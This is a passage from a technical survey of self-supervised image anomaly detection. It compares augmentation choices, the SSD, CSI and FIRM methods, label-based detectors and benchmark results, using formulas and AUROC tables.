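The 95.2% is for the three-way version of CutPaste. Rotation prediction used different classifiers on the two datasets (KDE on CIFAR-10 and a Gaussian on MVTec AD), but that difference is unlikely to explain gaps of about 22 points in opposite directions.

Choosing an augmentation therefore means guessing what outliers will look like. Rotation suits outliers whose overall shape or layout differs from that of normal examples, and a pasted patch suits outliers with a local break in the surface.

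A simple model shows what a wrong guess costs. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, place normal examples around the point 0, real outliers around a and synthetic outliers around a′, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A classifier trained to separate normal examples from synthetic outliers measures only how far an input lies in the direction of a′. If θ is the angle between a and a′, its AUROC on real outliers is

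$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\|a\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For real outliers at a distance of 4, the AUROC is 99.8% when the directions agree, 92.1% at an angle of 60° and 50% at a right angle.

The distance of the synthetic outliers also matters, although it doesn't affect AUROC. The classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two training groups. If the synthetic outliers lie in the right direction but at a distance of 8, the boundary is at 4, and the classifier misses half of the real outliers. Choosing the wrong direction or distance harms a two-stage detector less, because its one-class classifier can use any direction in which the features vary. The augmentation still influences which directions those are.

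### Choosing the most visible change

Tack and colleagues propose a selection rule for CSI that needs only normal examples. They train a plain SimCLR network on the normal images, transform some of those images, and use AUROC to measure how well the network's score separates the transformed copies from the originals. They then use the transformation with the highest AUROC as the distribution augmentation.

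They tried six transformations on CIFAR-10, including the Sobel filter, which keeps little more than an image's edges. They trained with each one both as a view augmentation, whose copies the loss pulls together, and as a distribution augmentation, whose copies it pushes away. SimCLR without any of the six scores 87.9%.

| Transformation | Separability from originals | AUROC when pulled together | AUROC when pushed away |
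|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

All six transformations work better when the loss pushes their copies away. The two most visible ones help the most in that role and do the most harm when the loss pulls their copies closer. The gap for rotation is somewhat inflated because the 94.3% includes CSI's rotation classifier and its full score. Contrasting rotated copies alone gave 91.6%.

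The rule puts the best two transformations in the right order. It is less informative about the other four, whose results are within one point of each other. Cutout, for instance, is third in separability but fifth in detection. Six transformations on one dataset are also weak evidence for a general rule.

A person still has to choose the candidate transformations. Tack and colleagues want transformed copies that look like outliers but remain meaningful images. High separability alone does not guarantee this, since replacing every photograph with random static would probably give an almost perfect score but teach the network little about what the photographs show.

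The rule also does not cover the view augmentations, which matter at least as much. When Tack and colleagues removed random cropping from plain SimCLR, its AUROC fell from 87.9% to 55.7%. Removing colour jitter instead lowered it to 78.8%, and removing greyscale conversion lowered it to 78.4%.

The augmentation the rule selects depends on the data. In one test, Tack and colleagues used the Describable Textures Dataset as normal data and images of textiles as outliers. Textures look much the same at any angle, so the rule ranks Gaussian noise above rotation. CSI with noise did better than plain SimCLR, and CSI with rotation did worse.

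Yousef (2023) points out in *No Shifted Augmentations* that training with such copies assumes that the transformation changes the normal data and that the copies represent the real outliers well. The separability rule tests only the first assumption. Testing the second requires some knowledge of the real outliers.

### Rotation prediction on a screw

The screws in MVTec AD show how an augmentation can miss the real anomaly. They lie at random angles, so one photograph may show a screw at 30 degrees and another at 120. Rotating the first photograph by 90 degrees makes it look much like the second, so a network cannot determine from the image whether it has been rotated.

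From the screw alone, the network can do no better than give all four angles the same probability. To lower its loss further, it has to use a cue with a fixed orientation, such as the direction of the light. The light falls on a screw with a damaged thread as it does on any other, so the screw's features look normal and the one-class classifier accepts it.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, rotation prediction did worse than chance on screws, so the detector must also have picked up some difference that made damaged screws look more normal than sound ones. The same happened with scars in a random colour, so rotation is not the only cause.

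Someone building the detector could have predicted the failure without any damaged screws by testing the rotation classifier on undamaged screws held out of training. An accuracy near 25%, which is chance level, means that the network has learned nothing from the task. The separability rule should also predict the failure.

An augmentation can pass such a check and still work poorly. Capsules share a pose, yet rotation prediction reached only 71.8% on them. A large pasted patch should be easy to see on a screw, but training with it worked far worse than training with the thin scar. Both are local changes filled with pieces of the same image, so the gap probably comes mostly from their shape and size.

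### The charge of cherry-picking

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that much of the reported progress comes from augmentations that happen to match the anomalies in the test set. A hyperparameter is a setting fixed before training. In supervised learning, researchers tune hyperparameters on labelled validation data, but anomaly detectors are supposed to work without such data. Yoo and colleagues accuse researchers in the field of choosing augmentations by their test results instead, sometimes a different one for each dataset, and so creating an "illusion" of success.

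One of their examples is detectors trained with outside images as stand-ins for outliers. Researchers used a larger collection that contains CIFAR-10 for tests on CIFAR-10, but switched to a larger version of ImageNet for tests on ImageNet.

Yoo and colleagues tested 13 augmentations on 420 tasks to measure how much the choice matters. In 360 tasks, one class of a dataset was normal and another was anomalous. These classes came from Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two digit datasets. In the other 60, the researchers created the anomalies by blanking out a patch of the image, flipping it upside down or inverting its colours, so they knew exactly when the training augmentation matched the anomaly.

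The experiments used three detectors. A denoising autoencoder learns to undo the augmentation and flags images it reconstructs badly. An augmentation predictor works like Golan and El-Yaniv's transformation classifier. DeepSAD extends Deep SVDD by pushing the augmented copies away from the centre. The table gives the augmentation predictor's results on CIFAR-10 images.

| Training augmentation | Blanked-out patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | Other classes |
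|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flip | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Colour inversion | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
| Rotation, flip and shift | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

The matching augmentation does best for each kind of artificial anomaly, and the same holds for the other two detectors. A mismatched augmentation can be worse than none. On images with a blanked-out patch, nine of the 13 augmentations made the autoencoder significantly worse than one trained without augmentation. Only Cutout and the two versions of CutPaste improved it.

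The size of the augmentation matters as well as its type. The blanked-out patches in these tests averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% of the width helped the autoencoder, but patches of 60% or more hurt it.

An augmentation can also raise the average while lowering performance on particular outliers, so the average alone can hide a loss. With aeroplanes as the normal class, rotation made DeepSAD better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks. Plain Deep SVDD detects cars and trucks easily, probably because their pictures show ground where pictures of aeroplanes show sky.

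The artificial anomalies make the case for matching the augmentation to the anomaly look stronger than it is. When the two match, the network trains on the same kind of image it will have to flag, which is close to supervised learning. Yoo and colleagues concede that the benefit of matching may seem obvious. Matching is a less secure explanation for the results on the 360 class pairs, because nobody can measure in advance how well rotation matches the difference between, for example, a cat and a truck.

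None of the three detectors is contrastive. They take their scores directly from the training task instead of fitting a separate one-class classifier to frozen features, so choosing the wrong augmentation should hurt them more than it would hurt DROC or CutPaste.

This criticism still applies in part to the two-stage systems. Sohn and colleagues chose DROC's settings using labelled CIFAR-10 outliers. Li and colleagues designed CutPaste with industrial defects in mind and compared its variants on MVTec AD, the same benchmark they used for their main result, although they kept the same settings for all 15 categories.

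### What a builder can know in advance

One defense of these methods is that some guess is unavoidable. The neutral alternative is to scatter artificial outliers evenly over all possible inputs. Yoo and colleagues note that detectors trained this way would find the right boundary with unlimited data, but that filling a high-dimensional space would take an enormous number of outliers.

The guess is acceptable if it relies on information that the builder has before testing. For example, a factory engineer knows that most defects will be small faults in an item of the right kind, and can see from the normal photographs whether the item has a fixed pose. Yoo and colleagues accept that augmentations can bring in such expert knowledge when the type of anomaly is known. Their objection is strongest when nobody knows what anomalies to expect.

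The guess may not need to be precise either. On the 360 class pairs, rotation and flipping gave the largest gains for both detectors that were also tested without augmentation. Someone who knew only that the outliers would be objects of another class could have chosen rotation and done well on average. Similarly, CutPaste finds real defects that look little like the patches it pastes.

This answer works better for choosing between broad families, such as rotation and pasted patches, than for choosing details. An engineer would not know from general knowledge about factories that the thin scar improves results on screws and lowers them on cables.

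### Tuning with unlabelled anomalies

Several methods are designed to choose such details automatically. *DSV* (Yoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) ranks trained detectors by estimating how well each one's augmentation matches the anomalies. The estimate uses the unlabelled test data, which contain both normal examples and anomalies. On 21 tasks, DSV outperformed a wide range of baselines. Its main drawback is the computation needed to train a detector for every setting before comparing them.

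ST-SSAD, the later method by Yoo and colleagues, avoids this by adjusting the augmentation during training. It alternates between two steps. One trains the detector to separate normal images from synthetic outliers, and the other changes the size and shape of the synthetic defect, or the angle of rotation, to reduce a validation loss. That loss uses a set V of features from unlabelled images, some of them anomalous:

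$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}=\frac{1}{2|V|}\sum_{z\in V}\left(\|z-\mu_{\text{normal}}\|+\|z-\mu_{\text{synthetic}}\|\right).$$

Here μ_normal and μ_synthetic are the mean features of the normal training images and of the synthetic outliers. The method first rescales the features to a fixed total spread, so that training can't lower the loss just by shrinking them.

Suppose there is one feature, with normal images at 0 and a real anomaly at 2, and V contains one image of each kind. The loss is 1 if the synthetic outliers are also at 2, 1.15 if the augmentation changes nothing and leaves them at 0, and 1.21 if they overshoot to 4. The loss is lowest when the synthetic outliers coincide with the real anomaly, even though the images in V are unlabeled.

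Yoo and colleagues tested ST-SSAD on 23 types of defect from four MVTec AD categories, one type at a time. It had the best score on nine. Its mean AUROC was 72.2%, compared with 68.4% for the same augmentation with sizes drawn at random, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The gain was clearer on photographs of house numbers, where ST-SSAD tuned the angle of rotation. It averaged 80.6% over 18 pairs of digits, compared with 71.4% for random angles. It reached 94.4% with 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly, as one might expect, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

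The method can only search within the family of augmentations it starts from. Its synthetic defect is a soft dark spot, so no setting can imitate a bright oil stain on a tile or a long thread on a carpet. The method scored 55.4% on the stains and 48.3% on the threads, both lower than the scores with random sizes.

The fixed three-way CutPaste did much better on the same four categories, averaging 91.8% in experiments by Li and colleagues. They tested all of a category's defect types together, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points. A dark spot resembles Cutout, which was already a weak training task for defects. Tuning the spot's size evidently helped less than pasting real image content would have.

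Both DSV and ST-SSAD need unlabelled data that contain real anomalies. A factory could use these methods if its unsorted photographs included defective items, but not if it had only photographs of sound ones.

The problem also extends beyond images. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, applies self-tuning to time series, where an anomaly may be a spike, a break or a shift in trend. In *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026) found that many recent detectors for graph data were tuned using labels that should not have been available. They propose choosing the settings by an internal measure instead and report that it works across ten such detectors.

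### Weighting a pool of augmentations

Mirzaei and colleagues choose augmentations without any anomalies, labelled or not. Their method, AutoAugOOD, starts from a pool of eight: rotation, shuffling, noise, Cutout, CutPaste, the Sobel filter, blur and MixUp, which blends images together. Before training, it proceeds as follows:

1. Apply each augmentation to the normal images.
2. Compute the features of all the images with CLIP, a network that others pretrained on pictures and their captions.
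3. Reduce every feature vector to a single number with t-SNE.
4. Measure how far each augmentation has shifted the distribution of these numbers, and turn the shifts into weights that sum to one.

During training, the method randomly selects augmentations according to these weights and applies them in sequence to make synthetic outliers. The detector learns from a contrastive loss and a classifier that separates normal images from synthetic outliers, and its score combines the two.

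As in CSI's rule, augmentations that change the normal data more get more weight, but the user doesn't have to choose just one. With a detector network trained from random weights, the AUROC was 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 95.3% on MVTec AD, although the per-category results in the appendix average 94.3% for MVTec AD. In the same comparison, CSI with its usual rotations scored 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 65.6% on MVTec AD. Over ten datasets, the new method averaged 92.5% and CSI about 82%. The new method's network was larger than CSI's ResNet-18, so the augmentations may not account for all of the difference.

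Mirzaei and colleagues also replaced the weighted pool with single augmentations, this time starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Source of synthetic outliers | CIFAR-10 (AUROC, %) | MVTec AD (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 59.4 |
| Rotation | 87.9 | 64.3 |
| Cutout | 78.4 | 68.2 |
| CutPaste | 83.9 | 95.0 |
| MixUp | 93.6 | 69.8 |
| Weighted pool | 96.9 | 95.9 |

On MVTec AD, CutPaste alone scores within a point of the weighted pool, and no other single augmentation in the table scores above 70%. The automatic weighting therefore depends on someone having put CutPaste in the pool, which Li and colleagues had developed for this kind of defect. On CIFAR-10, the gain is harder to trace to one augmentation. Using rotation alone does worse there than using no synthetic outliers, whereas Tack and colleagues found the opposite, so an augmentation's value also seems to depend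 on the network and the loss.

The weights have two further weaknesses. They come from CLIP features, so the method relies on a large outside dataset even when the detector's own network is trained from scratch. And t-SNE does not preserve large distances, so it may be a poor measure of how far an augmentation moves the data.

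## SSD: many unlabelled classes, and detectors trained with labels

DROC and CutPaste learn from one kind of object at a time, as did CSI in the tests described so far. Many collections of normal examples are more varied. A photo archive, for example, may show dozens of kinds of object, all of them acceptable, that nobody has sorted into classes. *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) introduces a detector for such collections. It trains an encoder with the plain SimCLR loss on a whole unlabelled dataset, without rotated copies, and then fits a single Gaussian to the encoder's features. The test datasets have class labels, which SSD ignores, so it can be compared with detectors that use them.

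### Dividing by the variance

SSD's encoder is a ResNet-50, which describes each image by 2,048 features. The detector scores a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ of the training features. The covariance matrix Σ can be split into directions q_j at right angles to each other, with a variance λ_j along each, and the distance is then a sum over these directions:

$$D(x)=\sum_{j}\frac{\left(q_j^{\top}(f(x)-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

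Without the division by λ_j, this would be the ordinary squared distance, which depends mostly on the directions in which normal images vary the most. Suppose there are two directions, with variances of 100 and 1. A normal image lies 12 units from the mean along the first and 0.5 along the second, and an outlier lies 3 units along the first and 5 along the second. Their ordinary squared distances are 144.25 and 34, so the outlier looks more normal. After the division, the distances are 1.69 and 25.09, so the outlier is correctly placed farther from the mean.

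Sehwag and colleagues checked whether real features behave like this. They used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as outliers, and measured how well each direction separated the two. The directions with the largest variance separated them worst, probably because those directions describe how normal images differ from each other, such as frogs from trucks, and a house number can fall anywhere in that range. House numbers stand out more easily in directions where normal images hardly differ.

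They also tried dividing the training features into several clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, and scoring an image by its nearest cluster. This helped with features from earlier layers. It made detection worse with features from the last layers, which detect outliers best, so SSD uses one Gaussian for all the classes.

That is surprising, because a single Gaussian treats the gaps between classes as normal. This does little harm if most outliers differ from the training data in a low-variance direction instead of falling between two classes. Estimation error may also matter. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into ten clusters leaves only about 5,000 images to estimate each matrix.

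### Large batches and many classes

SSD trains with batches of 512 images, while DROC worked best with 32. A batch of 512 gives each view 1,022 negatives. With ten equally common classes, about 102 of those negatives belong to the same class as the view, and with 100 classes only about ten do. Class collision is much rarer than in one-class training, so most of the comparisons train the network to distinguish classes.

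Uniformity could still cause problems, but SSD fits its Gaussian to the encoder's features rather than the projection head's output. The encoder's features can still have many low-variance directions, to which the Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight.

### Results without labels

The table compares SSD with other detectors that train on CIFAR-10 without labels. The Deep SVDD result comes from Sehwag and colleagues. The results for the other detectors, including CSI, come from Tack and colleagues, who also ran CSI on whole datasets. Glow is a generative model that assigns a probability density to each image.

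| Detector, with CIFAR-10 as normal | SVHN as outliers (AUROC, %) | CIFAR-100 as outliers (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Density under Glow | 8.3 | 58.2 |
| Deep SVDD | 14.5 | 52.1 |
| GOAD | 96.3 | 77.2 |
| Rotation prediction | 97.6 | 79.0 |
| Prediction of rotation and position | 97.8 | 82.3 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 89.2 |
| SSD | 99.6 | 90.6 |

Deep SVDD's AUROC on SVHN is 14.5%, which means it usually rates a house number as more normal than a CIFAR-10 photograph. Reversing its score would give 85.5%, but someone with only normal examples wouldn't know to do that. Glow fails in the same way, apparently because pictures of house numbers are simple and Glow assigns simple pictures a high density. Correcting for the complexity of each image raises Glow's AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0%.

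SSD and CSI perform similarly on both sets of outliers. SSD uses a larger network than CSI's ResNet-18, while CSI averages its score over many augmented copies of each test image. SSD performs this well without rotated copies, which suggests that these copies matter less when the normal data already contain many classes.

Faulty resizing inflates some dataset-vs-dataset scores. Tack and colleagues found resizing artefacts in two popular outlier sets, drawn from ImageNet and the scene collection LSUN. When they resized the images properly, CSI's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 93.3% on ImageNet and from 97.5% to 90.3% on LSUN. The AUROC of rotation prediction fell further on LSUN, from 89.2% to 77.7%.

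SSD does much worse when the two CIFAR datasets change places. With CIFAR-100 as normal, its AUROC is 94.9% on SVHN but only 69.6% on CIFAR-10. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) offer a way to measure the difficulty of such pairs in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They train classifiers on the classes of both datasets together and record how much probability these classifiers give to the normal classes when shown an outlier. The measure is the logarithm of that average probability:

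$$\text{CLP}=\log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in\text{normal classes}}p(k\mid x)\right),$$

where D is the set of outliers. Converted back to probabilities, the values for SVHN against CIFAR-10 are at most 0.05%. The CIFAR-100 classes range from 0.06% to 45% against CIFAR-10, so some are easy to detect and others very hard. With CIFAR-100 as normal, every CIFAR-10 class lies between 1% and 7%, so none of them is easy.

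Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025) report a much higher result, 99.9% for both CIFAR pairs, in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*. Their method is close to SSD. They train a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, reduce the number of features, cluster the features with a graph algorithm and measure the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The graph algorithm does not explain the rise from 69.6%, because ordinary k-means clustering gave the same 99.9%. Sehwag and colleagues had also found that extra clusters lowered SSD's performance. Salhab and colleagues did not rerun SSD in their own set-up or test the detector without the feature reduction, so the source of the gain is unclear. Almost perfect separation without labels is hard to believe, because CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks and buses that look much like the trucks in CIFAR-10.

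### Detectors that use class labels

When the normal examples have labels, most detectors start from an ordinary classifier. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability, called its softmax confidence, as the score and assumes that this will be lower for unfamiliar images. ODIN softens the probabilities with a temperature and alters the input slightly before scoring. The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to the classifier's features for each class and measures the distance to the nearest one.

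The label-based results below come from the comparison by Winkens and colleagues, whose own method combines labels with contrastive training.

| Detector | Labels | CIFAR-100 normal, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR-10 normal, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR-10 normal, SVHN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Yes | 77.1 | 86.4 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | Yes, and outliers for tuning | 77.2 | 85.8 | 96.7 |
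| Mahalanobis | Yes, and outliers for tuning | 77.5 | 88.2 | 99.1 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes, and outliers for training | 75.7 | 93.3 | 98.4 |
| Winkens and colleagues | Yes | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |
| CSI | No | – | 89.2 | 99.8 |
| SSD | No | 69.6 | 90.6 | 99.6 |

When CIFAR-10 is the normal data, SSD beats softmax confidence by 4.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.7 points on SVHN, although it uses no labels. When CIFAR-100 is the normal data, it does worse than all the label-based detectors in the table.

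The Mahalanobis figure of 77.5% depends on labelled outliers, which the original detector uses to weight the distances it combines from several layers of the network. Sehwag and colleagues got only 55.3% on this pair when they scored a supervised network by Mahalanobis distance. Winkens and colleagues got 63.9% from a classifier's last features before adding any of their improvements.

Whether SSD beats supervised training on this pair therefore depends on the scoring rule. SSD's 69.6% is well above the 55.3% of the supervised network scored with the Mahalanobis distance, but the same paper reports 78.0% for plain softmax confidence. Softmax confidence is the more demanding baseline, since it needs no outliers and almost no extra computation. The network evidently learned something useful for this pair from the labels that the Mahalanobis distance does not capture.

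Sehwag and colleagues also compared SSD with supervised networks on 23 pairs of datasets, scoring both with the Mahalanobis distance. In their table, SSD does better on 15 pairs, the supervised networks do better on five, and three are tied, although they write in the text that SSD wins on 16. SSD's lead would probably shrink if the supervised networks could use softmax confidence on pairs like CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

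The result with ImageNet as normal and ImageNet-O as outliers is hard to interpret. One of the two networks scores 45.2%, worse than chance, and the other 75.5%, but two tables in the paper label the ImageNet columns in opposite ways, so it is unclear whether SSD or the supervised network failed. The answer could change the main count of wins. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detectors, that ImageNet-O's images were chosen to fool the softmax confidence of a ResNet-50. That would make the supervised network more likely to fail, but Mahalanobis distance is a different score, so this is only a hint. Whichever network failed, the way the images were chosen also makes ImageNet-O a biased test for comparing detectors.

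CSI's results on larger photographs are also mixed. Tack and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-30 without labels and tested it on eight outside datasets. It did better than the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier on five datasets and worse on three. The means were nearly equal, at 89.9% against 90.1%, but CSI scored 89.2% against 79.8% on pictures of food and 78.3% against 90.5% on pictures of places.

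### Contrastive training with labels

A supervised contrastive loss treats all images in a batch that share a label as positives, so the network pulls images of the same class together instead of pushing them apart. Sehwag and colleagues use this loss in SSD+, a version of SSD for labelled data, and report better detection than with SSD.

Tack and colleagues similarly adapted CSI to use labels. They treat each combination of class and rotation as a separate class and score an image by softmax confidence. With four rotations averaged at test time, labels raise AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 89.2% to 92.2%. Against SVHN, AUROC falls from 99.8% to 97.9%, perhaps because softmax confidence is a weaker score there. The largest gain, from 78.3% to 94.0%, is on ImageNet-30 with pictures of places as outliers.

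Rotated copies still help in this setting. Supervised contrastive training without them gives 88.6% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly less than CSI gets without labels.

Winkens and colleagues keep the two losses separate. They argue that a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its training classes apart. If the horizontal position of a point is enough to separate two classes, the network can discard the vertical position, and it then misses an outlier that differs only vertically. Contrastive training makes the network distinguish all the images from each other, so it keeps more information. In their toy example of this kind, adding contrastive training raised AUROC from 67% to 100%.

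Their method works as follows:

1. Train the encoder with the contrastive loss alone for many epochs.
2. Continue for fewer epochs with the sum of the contrastive loss and a weighted classification loss.
3. Soften the class labels during this second stage, so that the network aims for slightly less than full certainty. This keeps the features of each class in a tighter cluster.
4. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and score a new image by its highest density under any of them.

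An ablation tests contrastive training and softened labels separately and together. With CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as outliers, AUROC is 63.9% with neither, 72.1% with contrastive training, 74.1% with softened labels and 78.3% with both. Contrastive training helps a detector based on Gaussians, but softened labels, a very small change to ordinary training, help about as much. The final result is only 1.2 points above softmax confidence in the paper's comparison.

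Contrastive training has a larger advantage when the outliers closely resemble normal images. With CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as outliers, it adds 18 points where the measure above lies between −5 and 0. The contrastive detector still makes mistakes on some of the most confusing classes, and some of its worst are accepting pickup trucks and buses as CIFAR-10 trucks or cars.

Such a hybrid can also use unlabelled images in the contrastive stage. Winkens and colleagues argue that this would be valuable in medical imaging, where routine scans are plentiful and removing the unusual ones by hand would be expensive.

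### Learning from a few known outliers

Sometimes a few examples of the outliers are available. Sehwag and colleagues add them in a version called SSD_k, which uses k images from each class of the outlier dataset. It fits a second Gaussian to the outliers and subtracts one distance from the other:

$$s_k(x)=D_{\text{normal}}(x)-D_{\text{outlier}}(x).$$

An image gets a high anomaly score if it is far from the normal examples and close to the known outliers. Because there are so few known outliers, the method creates more by augmentation and shrinks their covariance matrix toward a simpler one.

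With five images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 50 outliers in total, SSD's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rises from 69.6% to 78.2%. This matches the softmax confidence of a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled images. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, five images from each of the 100 classes make 500 outliers, but AUROC rises only from 90.6% to 93.1%.

These conditions are favourable because the known outliers come from the same classes as the test outliers. A hospital with a few scans of one rare disease cannot expect them to help as much in detecting a different one. OpenOOD v1.5's results for outlier exposure, which trains a detector with outside images, support this caution. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, outlier exposure had the best AUROC, 88.3%, on outliers similar to those images. On less similar outliers, its AUROC was only 81.4%, and several detectors trained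 without outliers did better.

### Many detectors under one protocol

The comparisons so far mix results from papers that used different networks and tuning rules. Surveys often have the same problem. For example, Tamang and colleagues take the benchmark values in their survey from the original papers without rerunning the detectors.

Zhang and colleagues instead ran the detectors themselves. On the smaller datasets, they trained the same ResNet-18 for 100 epochs wherever the method allowed it, and repeated the training three times. Detectors with adjustable settings could be tuned on outliers whose classes did not appear in the test. The benchmark divides the test outliers into near ones, which resemble the normal images, and far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and places.

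CSI is in the benchmark, while SSD, Deep SVDD and CutPaste are not. The table compares CSI with detectors that start from a classifier.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 69.4 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
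| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 82.9 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 82.4 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| CSI | 89.5 | 92.0 | 66.3 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, CSI is slightly better than softmax confidence but worse than nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour detector applies one of the simplest one-class classifiers to features from an ordinary classifier trained with labels, so it replaces only the first stage of the approach. A classifier with an added rotation-prediction task does even better on near outliers, at 92.7%.

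With CIFAR-100 as normal, CSI scores 11.5 points lower than softmax confidence on far outliers. A classifier built on CSI's features classifies 61.6% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training, so the features seem to represent the 100 classes poorly. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of classifier reaches 91.2%, close to the 90.2% that Tack and colleagues got from CSI features learned without labels. The benchmark therefore probably tests a version of CSI whose encoder was trained without labels.

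The Mahalanobis results match the earlier warning. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and outliers that resemble it, the detector reaches only 58.7%, even though it could be tuned on separate outliers. The relative version, which takes the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, reaches 80.2%. The subtracted distance has the same form as SSD's entire score, so a measure that works well on contrastive features can be mostly background noise on features trained with labels.

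No detector is best on every dataset. ASH, which removes most of a network's late activations and simplifies the rest, is the best in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Special training methods did well on the small datasets, while the best ImageNet results came from applying a new score to an existing classifier. Zhang and colleagues did not have enough computing power to train CSI on ImageNet, so its advantage on small images may not carry over to large datasets.

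The benchmark also tests whether detectors wrongly reject familiar objects that merely look different. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet classes to the normal test images, most detectors lost more than ten points on near outliers. The score for softmax confidence fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Contrastive training might help, because it teaches an encoder to ignore changes in colour and cropping, but this is a guess without an ImageNet result for CSI.

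### Large pretrained and vision-language models

Networks trained on large outside collections do far better on the pair that is hardest for SSD, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. SSD scores 69.6% on this pair, while HyperAI's leaderboard lists 98.0% for a large pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Unlike SSD, the transformer uses class labels and outside images, and those images may include the same kinds of animals and vehicles as the outliers.

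CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, reaches 94.7% on the same leaderboard. For this result, it was given the class names of both datasets, so it had information about the outliers that a detector trained only on normal examples lacks.

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet under stricter conditions, giving it only the names of the normal classes. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet and with DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large image collection. To DINOv2 they added a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. All three networks were of the same type and size. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinary classifier on far outliers, but results on near outliers were mixed. DINOv2 did better than the ordinary classifier in every case.

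DINOv2's results support using self-supervised features, but not training only on normal examples, since most of its training images came from elsewhere. The results also don't show how SSD or CSI would compare with a vision-language detector on ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues tested neither method there. A comparison on an unsorted photo archive would also have to account for CLIP needing a list of names for everything that counts as normal, while SSD needs only the pictures.

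## FIRM and later losses that pull normal examples together

DROC and CSI reduce class collision, but their contrastive loss still falls when the representations of two upright horses move apart. Lunardi and colleagues remove that incentive with FIRM (Focused In-distribution Representation Modeling), a contrastive loss that treats every normal image in a batch as a positive for every other normal image. Each synthetic outlier, such as a rotated copy or an image with a pasted patch, has only its own second view as a positive, as in ordinary contrastive learning.

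### Positives and negatives in one batch

Every image in a batch B appears as two views. Let i⁺ be the other view of the image behind view i, and let y_i be 1 for a view of a normal image and −1 for a view of a synthetic outlier. FIRM's set of positives is

$$P(i)=\begin{cases}\{\,j\in B:\ j\neq i,\ y_j=1\,\} & \text{if } y_i=1,\\[2pt] \{\,i^{+}\} & \text{if } y_i=-1.\end{cases}$$

With z_i as the projection head's output for view i, scaled to length one, the loss is

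$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FIRM}}=\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}-\log\frac{\exp(z_i^{\top}z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in B\setminus\{i\}}\exp(z_i^{\top}z_a/\tau)}.$$

When P(i) = {i⁺} for every view, the loss is the ordinary contrastive loss. In the supervised contrastive loss with two labels, "normal" and "synthetic outlier", all views with the same label are positives for each other.

A batch of two normal images, A and B, and two synthetic outliers, R and S, has eight views, two per image. Each of the three rules treats these views differently.

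| Rule | Positives of A₁ | Negatives of A₁ | Positives of R₁ | Negatives of R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A₂ | B₁, B₂ and all outlier views | R₂ | S₁, S₂ and all normal views |
| Supervised contrastive | A₂, B₁, B₂ | All outlier views | R₂, S₁, S₂ | All normal views |
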